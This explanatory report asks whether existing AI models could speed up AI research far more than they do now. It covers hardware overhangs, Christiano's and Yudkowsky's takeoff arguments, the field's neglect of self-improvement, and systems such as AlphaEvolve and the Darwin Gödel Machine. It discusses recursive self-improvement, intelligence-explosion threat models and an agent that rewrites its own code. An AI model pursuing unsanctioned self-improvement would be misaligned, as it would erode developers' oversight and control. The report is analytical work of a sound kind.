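# Is there a capability overhang in AI self-improvement?

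## What is a self-improvement overhang?

A self-improvement overhang is the gap between how much today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems could speed up AI development if developers used them well and how much they speed it up now. AI companies already hand part of their own research to their models, which write code, run experiments and grade other models' answers. If the models could do far more of this work, AI progress could speed up abruptly once someone found a better way to use them, even without a new chip or a new model. Researchers disagree about whether such a gap exists and how wide it might be.

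Using AI in this work is called AI research automation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development (R&D), from a coding assistant to a process that AI systems drive from end to end. The paper came out of an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) argues that a machine far better than every human at intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. This kind of loop, in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved system does the next round, is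 now usually called recursive self-improvement. Some writers reserve the term for a loop that runs without human help. An overhang can exist even if people make every important decision in AI research, for example if they get only half the help their models could give them.

### The older idea: hardware overhang

An early use of "overhang" in this field concerns computer hardware. In 2010, Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* summarised a talk he had given with Carl Shulman about how suddenly AI would pull away from human abilities after first matching them. They argued that this depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. If hardware arrives last, the first human-level AI needs about the largest computer its builders can afford, so they have little computing power left to run more copies, and the growth of hardware limits the speed of further progress. If software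 arrives last, chips keep getting cheaper while researchers still lack the ideas. By the time someone has the ideas, the world has much more computing power than one such AI needs, and the AI's owners can immediately run many copies, or faster or bigger ones. Sandberg called that surplus a hardware overhang. The argument implies, a little counterintuitively, that the later human-level AI arrives, the more sudden its effects will be.

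AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* gives much the same definition and adds the opposite case, in which the software comes first, running it is very expensive, and powerful AI stays rare for a while. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes algorithms. If the old ones were poor, a new one can get far more out of computers that people already own. Usage has since drifted. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* says that researchers use the phrase in several incompatible senses, and proposes that anyone who keeps it should define it each time. Its best candidate for a definition is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, which differs considerably from what Sandberg meant.

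A commenter on that post asked how much more intelligence AI-aided research could quickly get out of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people in all areas) if its computing power stayed fixed. That question is close to the subject of this report, and it also applies to models well short of AGI. In a self-improvement overhang, the unused resource is the abilities of existing models instead of computing power, and what is missing is knowledge of how to apply those abilities to AI research. As with a hardware overhang, the more of the unused resource has built up by the time the missing part arrives, the larger the jump in capability.

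The analogy with computing hardware is imperfect, though. Chips got cheaper because people wanted them for many purposes, so a stock could build up whether or not anyone had an AI to run on it. The models that might speed up AI research belong to the companies that most want faster AI research, so such a valuable gain should not go unused for long. Computing power is also fairly easy to measure, whereas nobody can tell by inspecting a model what it could do for a research team that has not yet worked out how to use it.

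### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who thinks that AI has a lot of unrealised room to improve AI may have any of these in mind:

- AI developers underuse the models they already have.
- Researchers have left methods for self-improvement underexplored.
- Outsiders underrate the progress that developers have already made.

Toner and colleagues report that an employee of a leading AI company described at the CSET workshop how he used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments for training future models, far more than he could have built by himself. If a colleague with the same tools and need still builds them one at a time, the difference in their output is underuse, and the colleague could close it by copying him. Using more computing power for each task would also reduce underuse, as would a better scaffold, the program around a model that gives it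 tools, memory and a procedure for working. Improvements that leave the model itself unchanged, like these, are fixed-model gains.

Underexplored methods are different because somebody has to invent them, or at least try them seriously, before anyone can adopt them. One meaning of "overhang" that commenters collect under *Taboo “compute overhang”* is the likelihood that a field has missed low-hanging fruit, given how much research effort has gone into it. Low effort is evidence of an overhang only when there is also some sign that the few serious attempts succeeded, because a field may neglect a topic that is unpromising.

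The claim about outsiders is well founded, because most frontier research happens inside companies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes it hard for observers and policymakers to judge the rate of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a trend line based only on public models can miss an acceleration that shows up when unreleased models are included.

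All of this could be true without there being an overhang. An overhang consists of gains that nobody has taken yet, so it excludes gains that someone has taken but kept hidden. Evidence that companies have quietly sped up their research can therefore count against an overhang.

People confuse the disclosure of secret AI progress with the use of an overhang because both can come as a shock. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the outside world. To the public, that would feel just like the sudden use of an overhang. But using an overhang speeds up research at that moment, whereas a disclosure only corrects people's beliefs about how fast research was already moving.

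An estimate of an overhang has to name the developer or group of developers it covers, because a gain that one company has taken may still be unused at its rivals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the statement that ETV Bharat carried, McCandlish defended this partly by saying that naming the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That defence makes sense only if other developers have not already found the same ways to speed up. He also called the material commercially sensitive, so his remark is weak evidence that they haven't.

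### A simple measure

The size of an overhang can be written as the achievable speed-up divided by the realised speed-up. The realised speed-up is the current pace of AI development, with AI help, divided by the pace the same developers would manage without AI. The achievable speed-up has the same baseline, but replaces the current pace with the fastest pace developers could reach within a stated period, such as a year, using the same models, staff and computing power.

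Suppose, for illustration, that a company's use of AI makes its AI development 1.9 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and that the best use within reach would make it 3 times as fast. The overhang is 3 ÷ 1.9, or about 1.6, so work that now takes the company twelve months would take a little over seven and a half with the best use. A ratio of 1 would mean no overhang, however large the two speed-ups were. An outsider who agrees about the 3 but believes the company has so far reached only 1.3 would calculate an overhang of about 2.3 and expect a large speed-up, when a good part of it has already happened.

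The achievable speed-up needs a stated period because, without a time limit, some possible method would surely make today's models much more useful. A reply under *Taboo “compute overhang”* makes a similar point about hardware. With arbitrarily good methods, developers could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so it is uninformative to say that enough already exists given the best possible methods. Another comment adds that even knowing every possible design would not tell us how long researchers will take to find them. The numerator is therefore partly a forecast of what people will discover within the period.

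That is one reason why nobody can observe it. Another is that a company that reached the achievable pace would make it the realised pace. Experiments can set a lower limit on the achievable speed-up. If a team shows that a new scaffold doubles what a model gets done on some research task, the achievable speed-up is probably higher than it looked before, though doubling output on one task may barely change the pace of the whole company. There is no similar way to find an upper limit, because a better search might have found methods that a failed search missed.

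The denominator is also hard to measure. Companies often ask their own staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, objecting to its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR was wary partly because of a controlled trial it ran in early 2025. Its researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) recalls that software developers in the trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

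### Uplift, acceleration and two yardsticks

Many disputes about these numbers come from comparing speeds of different things. Uplift is how many times more a person or team gets done with AI help than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier reference period. A company can have a lot of one without much of the other.

Kwa works through the steps that separate them, in an analysis that some of his colleagues disagree with. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that AI lets a researcher produce 4 times as much code, and that coding took up half of the working day before AI. Kwa's simplest model uses a standard economic formula, Cobb-Douglas, in which research output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the time. If AI gives no help with thinking, planning and writing, the uplift is 4^0.5, or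 2. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which does not grow when researchers get more done. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of R&D is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power unchanged, the uplift of 2 from 4 times as much code makes R&D 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times as fast.

METR (2026) also expected the self-reported speed figures in its May 2026 survey of AI use to overstate the change in the value of the work. One reason, according to Kwa, is that people use AI to write plenty of code they would never have bothered to write by hand, and much of it has little value. One of his examples from METR is a program that diagrams the dependencies between all the tasks in a project.

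Eric Thomas illustrates acceleration with a made-up example in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. If a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on some index of capability and now gain 30, the acceleration is 2. More computing power, more staff or better data could explain part of that, so an acceleration of 2 does not show that AI doubled the pace. An unusually slow reference period would also inflate the figure. There may also be uplift without any acceleration, if each advance is harder to find than the last and the extra output only keeps progress steady. The speed-up in the ratio above isolates what AI contributes to the pace of the whole effort. Measured acceleration can be used to estimate it only after accounting for the other causes and for any AI help that researchers already had in the reference period.

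Measuring acceleration also requires a measure of capability, and two are widely used. One, METR's time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has even odds on tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may need only minutes and may still fail at shorter tasks. Horizons have grown exponentially, but the acceleration is 1 for as long as the doubling time stays the same. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* cites METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months, or slightly more than a tripling each year. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, the acceleration would be 2.

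A capabilities index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model, so progress can still be measured after models get nearly everything right on an individual test. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Benchmarks favour work that is easy to mark, so an index based on them does too. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR raised this concern about Anthropic's index and said it might overstate real improvement.

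### What a large overhang would require

A large overhang requires valuable research work that current models could do but that developers either do not give them or do not know how to give them. Anyone who believes in one would also need to explain why that work goes undone. Toner and colleagues note that researchers at the leading companies know their models well enough to pick suitable tasks, that these companies develop models with AI research in mind, and that competition pushes everyone to automate as fast as possible. Sandberg made a similar point in 2010 about removing the software limits on AI, arguing that if it were easy, somebody would presumably have done it. Possible explanations include new models arriving faster than teams can reorganise around them, and security rules keeping the models away from the most useful work.

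The unused help must also relieve a real constraint. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, the realised speed-up of 1.9 in the invented example corresponds to an uplift of about 3.2, and the achievable speed-up of 3 to an uplift of about 7.4. To close this 1.6-fold gap in the pace of research, researchers would have to get more than twice as much done with no extra computing power. That seems hard to achieve through better prompts. It would be easier if some of the gain came from running experiments with less computing power. Halving the computing power that each experiment needs has the same effect as doubling the supply, and by the same rule that alone would raise the pace by about 37%.

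Finally, the gain has to come quickly. If developers take three years to find and adopt a method, they will have newer AI models by then, and the improvement will be part of the ordinary trend. Whether a quick gain would fade or lead to further gains is a separate question. The answer depends on whether the feedback loop outweighs diminishing returns, which researchers study with growth models such as the one in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

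## Does AI research neglect self-improvement?

The leading AI companies no longer neglect self-improvement as a whole. They have made automated AI research an explicit goal, though they may still be overlooking particular methods. A few years ago, it was plausible that few people had seriously tried to make AI improve AI, which would be the simplest explanation for a large overhang. Estimating the effort behind any one method takes a lot of guesswork, because nobody appears to have published a count of the papers, staff or computing power devoted to self-improvement.

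### Why researchers might neglect it

In 2023, a commenter in an online debate about whether modern AI systems could improve themselves wrote that nobody had yet worked out how large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, could learn through self-play. In self-play, a program learns by playing against itself, which is how programs such as AlphaZero became superhuman at board games. The commenter thought this gap was potentially a large overhang.

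Researchers have since tried it. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proposed treating a language model's abilities as its performance in a competitive game, so that the model can keep improving without new training data. The gap therefore lasted two or three years at most, which is still a long time in this field. METR's older estimate was that time horizons double every seven months. At that rate they grow more than tenfold in two years, so a method that arrives two years late is applied to much stronger models. Whether the delay created an overhang depends on how well the method works, which nobody could have known in 2023.

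Ordinary incentives could produce more gaps like this. AI companies depend on investment and product sales. A team that improves a chatbot can point to new customers, while a team that builds a research agent can at best claim to have made other teams faster. Academics need publications, and improving a score on a familiar benchmark is a safer way to get one than attempting self-improvement, which may take a year and fail. Researchers could therefore neglect self-improvement even if they think it is valuable, because other work is more likely to benefit them.

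Credit is especially hard to assign in AI research because progress comes from many sources. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, describes the work as a grinding pursuit of small gains in network design, training data and tooling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that each year these gains together roughly quadruple what a company gets from the same computing power. If a research agent contributed to a fifth of those changes, managers would struggle to tell how many of them the staff would have found without it.

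Self-improvement also had a reputation as science fiction. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 article on automated AI research, opens with *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison still found that Anthropic's concern about recursive self-improvement "feels pretty science-fiction". But sceptics in the 2023 debate had stronger reasons for doubt. A language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can edit the way a programmer edits code, and testing a new design properly means training a new model. One participant guessed that a serious search would need several thousand training runs at more than $2 million each, or many billions of dollars in total. If that was even roughly right, the field was avoiding an expensive gamble, and its low effort is weak evidence about whether good methods existed.

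Computing power is another source of conflict, because research agents use chips that could otherwise train models or serve customers. According to Hyperdimensional, a researcher with a new idea may spend months refining it, recruiting colleagues and persuading management to allocate computing power, a process that involves a lot of office politics. An agent that needs a large budget before it has produced anything would presumably struggle to get one.

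But moving computing power to research agents slows R&D less than one might expect. Suppose a company moves 10% of the computing power it uses for experiments to agents. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb for labour and computing power, losing those experiments slows R&D by about 5%. The agents make up for this if they raise the research staff's output by about 9%. If the company moves 30%, they have to raise it by about 34%. Good agents should easily manage 9%. So the agents' need for chips explains neglect while agents are poor, or when managers can't tell whether the agents have raised output enough, which is again the problem of credit.

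### Christiano's case that someone gets there early

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), gave a general reason to expect that people will soon exploit such gains. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) argues that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people want the thing, and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will build the worse version first. So before an AI transforms the world, somewhat weaker ones should already have changed it a great deal. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That would still be very fast by ordinary standards.

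Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later replied to the essay passage by passage in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In the passages he quotes, Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement and concludes that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Christiano also argues that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that would merely transform the world, and to collect six months of absurd profits.

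If there is an overhang, each intermediate gain is therefore a business opportunity. A tool that makes researchers 10% more productive is worth having long before anyone can build one that doubles their output, and a company that adopts it learns how to build the next. A large gain could stay unused only if it had no profitable smaller version, or if nobody was looking for it.

Planned Obsolescence's *AIs accelerating AI research*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, describes how AI systems could gradually take over AI research. Researchers hand a few simple tasks to the current models, which makes the next generation slightly easier to build. The next generation can do harder tasks, so researchers hand over more, and each round goes faster than the last until the AI systems do all the work. The post assumes that researchers delegate everything they productively can in every round, so its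 scenario can't be used to determine whether they underuse the models.

Christiano's account of human evolution suggests where his argument might fail for self-improvement. Critics of gradual takeoff often point out that humans transformed the planet while chimpanzees, with fairly similar brains, did not. Christiano replies that evolution was not optimising chimpanzees for usefulness. He argues that a process changes smoothly along the measure it optimises but can change abruptly along others, and that features of human technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. He expects AI's usefulness to grow smoothly because developers will optimise for it.

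But making a model more useful to customers doesn't always make it more useful for AI research. If developers spent years optimising chatbots for customers and paid little attention to whether models could do research, then by Christiano's reasoning, the models' research ability could have jumped once developers started paying attention to it. His argument is a good reason to expect no overhang if the field is already working hard on self-improvement, but it isn't evidence that the field is doing so.

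Christiano gives an example of a capability that developers leave alone for good reason. In 2018 he thought researchers could already have built AI systems that would, given enough time, learn on their own to arbitrarily high levels of ability. He wrote that they didn't bother because this mattered little for performance and the systems would have been extremely slow. Yudkowsky said he had no idea why Christiano brought it up, but it illustrates how a capability can be neglected without creating an overhang, at least on the hardware of the day.

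### Yudkowsky's reply

Five years before Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky (2013) set out an opposing view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks how large a return an AI gets when it puts its improvements back into improving itself. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron led to. The team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in small steps, and each step raised k and made the neutron level climb and then settle. Once k reached 1.0006, the neutron level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

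The same arithmetic applies to any loop of improvements. If each improvement leads on average to k more, and k is below 1, then one improvement eventually yields a total of 1/(1 − k), counting itself. That is 2 improvements when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Above 1, the total has no limit. Small, steady increases in k can therefore produce modest results for a long time and then enormous ones.

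Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

- With k below 1, improvements run out. If an AI gets only logarithmic returns from thinking harder about its own design, reinvesting them soon adds almost nothing.
- With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the world's progress.
- With k well above 1 for improvements that an AI can use immediately, the first system to get there improves very quickly, for example by rewriting its own software, without waiting for new chip factories.

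He thinks the last is likely, partly because humans never had the option. People invented farming, science and computers but couldn't use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself.

In his 2021 comments, Yudkowsky uses the nuclear reactor analogy to dispute Christiano's claim about mediocre systems. He says a reactor behaves very differently when its neutron multiplication factor, k, is 1.001 than when it is 0.999. He agrees that a mediocre self-improver will exist before a highly capable one, but objects that the essay's argument depends on a gap of years, while its claim would still be true if the gap were a month or even an hour.

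The length of each round matters more than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests. Just past the threshold, a loop can be very slow. If k is 1.001, doubling takes about 700 rounds, which is nearly two years if a round takes a day and more than 170 years if each round means three months of training a new model. Timing also mattered in the reactor he describes. About 0.6% of its neutrons arrived late, and k stayed above 1 only because of them. Had k been 1.0006 without them, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he means the reactor as a simple example, not an argument by analogy. In AI research, the speed of the loop depends on how many improvements developers can put to use within days. These include better scaffolds but not methods that require training a new frontier model from scratch.

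Yudkowsky also denies that near-misses are usually almost as valuable as the versions that succeed. He says that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He also says that AlphaGo, the first program to beat top human players at Go, broke the trend in computer Go with few new ideas. In his view, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because only Google DeepMind knew how to combine so many existing pieces. Yudkowsky hand-picked these cases, and Christiano, who considers such jumps historically uncommon, might fairly object to that. But they do show that jumps happen in AI, at least on narrow tasks.

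His most relevant point about neglect is that large investment tends to follow an exciting result, which the slightly worse AI may not have produced. He imagines a board putting $100 million into a project only after the better system has shown what it can do. A promising direction can therefore look dull and attract little funding, then suddenly attract a lot. Christiano instead expects people to see AGI coming and invest heavily beforehand. The past few years favour Christiano, because companies have been building data centres that need about a gigawatt of power before anyone has demonstrated a fully automated researcher. However, this investment has gone into computing power in general, so we can't infer from it how many people are working on any given route to self-improvement.

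### How crowded is the search?

Both men accept that the number of competitors matters. Yudkowsky describes two extremes. At one, a few leading projects don't publish, and their systems are so different that an improvement to one is no use to another. The first project to find the decisive improvement could then get far ahead of the rest. At the other extreme, many projects with similar systems trade improvements, so laggards catch up easily and no one gets far ahead. In 2013 he leaned towards the first, mainly because he expected very high returns, but he acknowledged that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing ideas, which had moved him somewhat towards the second.

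An overhang has less time to build up when more teams are looking for ways to improve AI research. Suppose a method exists that would make current models better at AI research, and each team looking for it has about a 10% chance a year of finding it. Two teams would take five years on average to find it, while fifty would take about ten weeks. If the method's benefit grows by 20% a year as models improve, it would be about 2.5 times as valuable after five years, but only 4% more valuable after ten weeks.

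This result assumes that the fifty teams search independently. If they all read the same papers, hire from the same universities and drop the same ideas as unfashionable, they may do no better than two teams. The result therefore depends on the number of distinct attempts at a particular method, which can be far smaller than the number of researchers in the field. Tom Davidson of Forethought guessed in an interview with Transformer that only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI. Each leading company employs high hundreds or thousands of research and engineering staff, so if Davidson is right, very few people choose most of the directions that everyone else pursues.

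Today's industry falls between Yudkowsky's extremes. It has only a few frontier developers, and Hyperdimensional expects the automation of their research to happen almost entirely out of public view. But most of their models have a similar underlying design, and staff carry knowledge from one company to another. Transformer mentions reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million to researchers at rival companies. Most researchers Transformer interviewed in 2025 believed that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones, because firms need to show investors their technical lead. Davidson warned that this could change once internal AI systems do most of the research, since a company might then gain more from keeping its best model to itself.

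Crowding supports Christiano's argument more than it weakens Yudkowsky's. Christiano's argument requires many competitors who can profit from half-finished versions. Yudkowsky's allows for any number of competitors, because he thinks that with high enough returns even a lead of days would be decisive. But his threshold supports an overhang only if a new method could push existing models across it. If AI instead crosses the threshold through a more capable model that took another year to train, the jump may be just as sudden, but people could not have gotten that gain from the models they already had.

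### The evidence on effort

People were automating parts of AI development long before companies announced it as a goal. Automated machine learning uses software to choose a model's settings, and neural architecture search, a branch of it, tries out network designs. Earlier still, researchers used evolutionary computation, which finds solutions by mutation and selection. Yudkowsky called it a significant subfield in 2013, but he thought automated design fell very far short of human design.

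He also estimated what it would take to do better. Evolution produced human intelligence with no insight and a vast number of attempts, while human engineers use a lot of insight and few attempts. An AI somewhere in between, less clever than a computer scientist but able to try far more ideas, might start a self-sustaining loop. His median guess was that this would take much more than an improved genetic algorithm but significantly less than a very fast team of John von Neumanns. He also allowed that AI might be useless at improving AI until it can do real computer science. If so, researchers who ignored self-improvement in the 2010s were sensible to do so, because the opportunity would have opened only when language models became competent programmers. That would leave far less time for an overhang to build up through neglect.

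*Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023) is a collection of cases compiled for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, with help from thirteen contributors. By late 2023, it included AI systems that replace human feedback in training and others that design circuits for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. Many of the people behind this work would probably have called it chip design or model training, so a count of papers with "self-improvement" in the title would miss it. This is one reason to doubt any simple claim that the field ignored the subject.

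AI self-improvement became a named research subject much more recently. Academic and corporate researchers organised a workshop on recursive self-improvement for the April 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. It was apparently the first formal workshop on the topic. Before then, academics who wanted to work on it had no obvious venue. The workshop is also a sign that this kind of neglect is ending.

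Automated AI research is an explicit milestone for every frontier developer, according to an early 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional. The essay reports that OpenAI was aiming for hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated research workforce in about two years. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern stage, which it defines as having a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI now aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

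Other statements are less specific. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025 that the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" because the previous model had helped to generate its training data. A few months earlier, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for improving algorithms, including those used to train the models behind it. Investors reward companies that look close to a breakthrough, so such remarks are weak evidence of how much work on self-improvement is going on. A goal with a date is somewhat better evidence because outsiders can hold the company to it, though they can't check a milestone that the company defines and measures itself.

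None of this measures how much effort goes into self-improvement research, and an estimate from Anthropic is only weak evidence. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it announced safeguards that would quietly make the model less effective at some AI research, out of concern about recursive self-improvement. Willison quotes the company's estimate that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This suggests that few of Anthropic's customers do the kind of work it worries about. But the estimate covers only requests that the safeguards target, on one company's model, and presumably leaves out Anthropic's own staff. The traffic is also large enough that a few well-funded laboratories could do a great deal of research within 0.03% of it.

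Planned Obsolescence's post, from the start of this period, also lacked this data. It had only anecdotes about researchers delegating simple tasks, such as one who put off coding for six hours while ChatGPT was down, and it called for more systematic collection. The most useful data now would be the share of each company's research computing power that goes to agents, broken down by what the agents work on. Staff numbers would help less, since a coding tool that a researcher builds for customers may also speed up the company's own research.

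### Universities and companies

Neglect by academics is more plausible than neglect by companies. Universities can test new scaffolds and train small models, but few can afford to repeat an experiment at the scale where frontier models behave differently. They also depend on companies for access to the best models, and Anthropic's safeguards show that a company may restrict their use for self-improvement research. Fable 5 would give users no notice when this happened, which Willison disliked. An academic whose experiment failed because of such a restriction could wrongly conclude that the method was poor. The work on language self-play was a collaboration between Meta's laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, and partnerships like that may be the most realistic way for academics to test such ideas at scale.

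The companies have the models and chips to work on self-improvement, and strong reasons to do so. They compete for a small number of researchers with pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a system that could do part of a researcher's job would be worth a lot to them. As Transformer notes, the company that automates its research first stands to gain a decisive advantage. The argument that products crowd out self-improvement is also much weaker now, because a coding agent is both a product and a research tool.

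Companies are more likely to neglect ideas that need a lot of computing power and take a long time to produce results. Academics can't afford to test these ideas, and company researchers can get quicker results from other work. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 research and engineering staff, of whom 800 look for gains within current methods and 200 look for new methods. AI could help both groups, since much of their work is coding, but the essay describes current models as weakest at proposing interesting hypotheses and research agendas. So even in a laboratory with 100,000 automated researchers, an unpopular idea could remain neglected unless a person with authority over the chips assigns some to it.

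The same essay suggests a way to find out how much the human researchers had missed. Amodei estimates that efficiency improves about fourfold a year with people doing most of the work. If automation gave a laboratory ten times as many researchers and its efficiency gains also grew tenfold, that would mean many good ideas had gone untried for lack of time. Hyperdimensional calls that unlikely and suggests that the rate of improvement might only double, or rise by 20%, because people had already been doing a pretty good job.

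## How do AI systems improve AI systems, and how large are the gains?

Most systems that improve AI automatically work by trial and error. A language model proposes a change, and the system tests it and keeps it if the score goes up. When the starting program is crude, this can more than double its benchmark score without changing the underlying model. The gains are much smaller when good engineers have already spent years improving the program, and those smaller gains are better evidence about whether an overhang exists.

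### The propose-and-test loop

The basic loop has five steps:

1. A language model reads some code, usually along with the results of earlier attempts, and writes a change.
2. A computer runs the changed version.
3. A scoring program measures the result, such as how fast the code runs or how many test problems it solves.
4. The system keeps the change or discards it.
5. The model sees the new results and proposes another change, until the budget runs out.

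Autoresearch, which OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is among the simplest systems of this kind. It repeatedly edits one program and keeps each edit that improves the score. Karpathy left it running for about two days on a 12-layer network in nanochat, his small project for training a chatbot. It found around 20 changes that made the network better at predicting text it had not trained on. All of them also improved a 24-layer network, and their benefits added up. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

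Amodei estimates that AI companies gain fourfold in efficiency each year, and at that rate an improvement of that size takes about a month. The comparison favors autoresearch, because far fewer people have worked on nanochat than on a frontier model. Some of the 20 changes may also be settings that an ordinary automatic tuner would have found. The changes carried over to a larger network, but improving nanochat did not improve the agent that made the changes.

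More elaborate systems differ mainly in how they choose an earlier version to build on. They also differ in what they change, which can be the scaffold, the training code, the training data or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Scaffold improvements are the most direct evidence of an overhang because the model stays the same, so anyone with the better scaffold could have had the gain the day the model came out. But the size of the overhang depends on the best scaffold people already had, which may be far better than the one the experiment started with.

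### Training code and kernels

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. According to Google Cloud, an evolutionary algorithm selects which programs to combine and change, several language models write the new versions, and the scores of those versions guide the next round. One target was a kernel (a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip) that multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster and that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

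Those two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. Greenblatt's rule of thumb for labour and computing power implies that 1% more computing power speeds up R&D by less than half a percent. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power on average. These savings are worth a lot of money to Google, but they barely change the pace of research.

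The labour saved may matter more. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. It also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel in language models, by up to 32.5%. Engineers rarely edit this code by hand because compilers already optimise it heavily. This looks like a real but narrow example of an unused gain, because an existing model found an improvement that excellent engineers had missed in code that mattered to their company.

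Kernels that seem faster when tested in isolation often don't perform as well in actual use. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents speed up kernels, then used those kernels in training three kinds of small model. In 55% of 38 cases with the simplest agent, a kernel that had seemed faster lost more than half of its speed-up or crashed. AlphaEvolve's 1% gain is more convincing because it is a reduction in Gemini's actual training time.

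AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so its work on Gemini creates a feedback loop, but a very weak one, because training the next Gemini 1% faster hardly makes the next AlphaEvolve better at finding kernels. Google has put many of these algorithms to use, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), so they no longer count towards its own overhang. Other companies may still be able to make similar gains. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, announced that any Google Cloud customer can now use the system.

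### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then goes through 80 rounds:

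- The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
- The parent examines the record of a task it failed and proposes one new feature for itself.
- It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
- The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
- Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

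The best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, up from 20% for the original agent. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The improvements were fairly mundane. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single passage of text, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. The extra attempts made the better agents more expensive to run.

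Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore have scored 50% from the day it came out. But those 30 points were not unused capability, because OpenHands, an open-source agent built by human programmers, already scored 51% on the same 200 tasks with the same model. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately started with a bare agent so that any improvement would be easy to see. Their result shows that software can rediscover good scaffold design, which is impressive.

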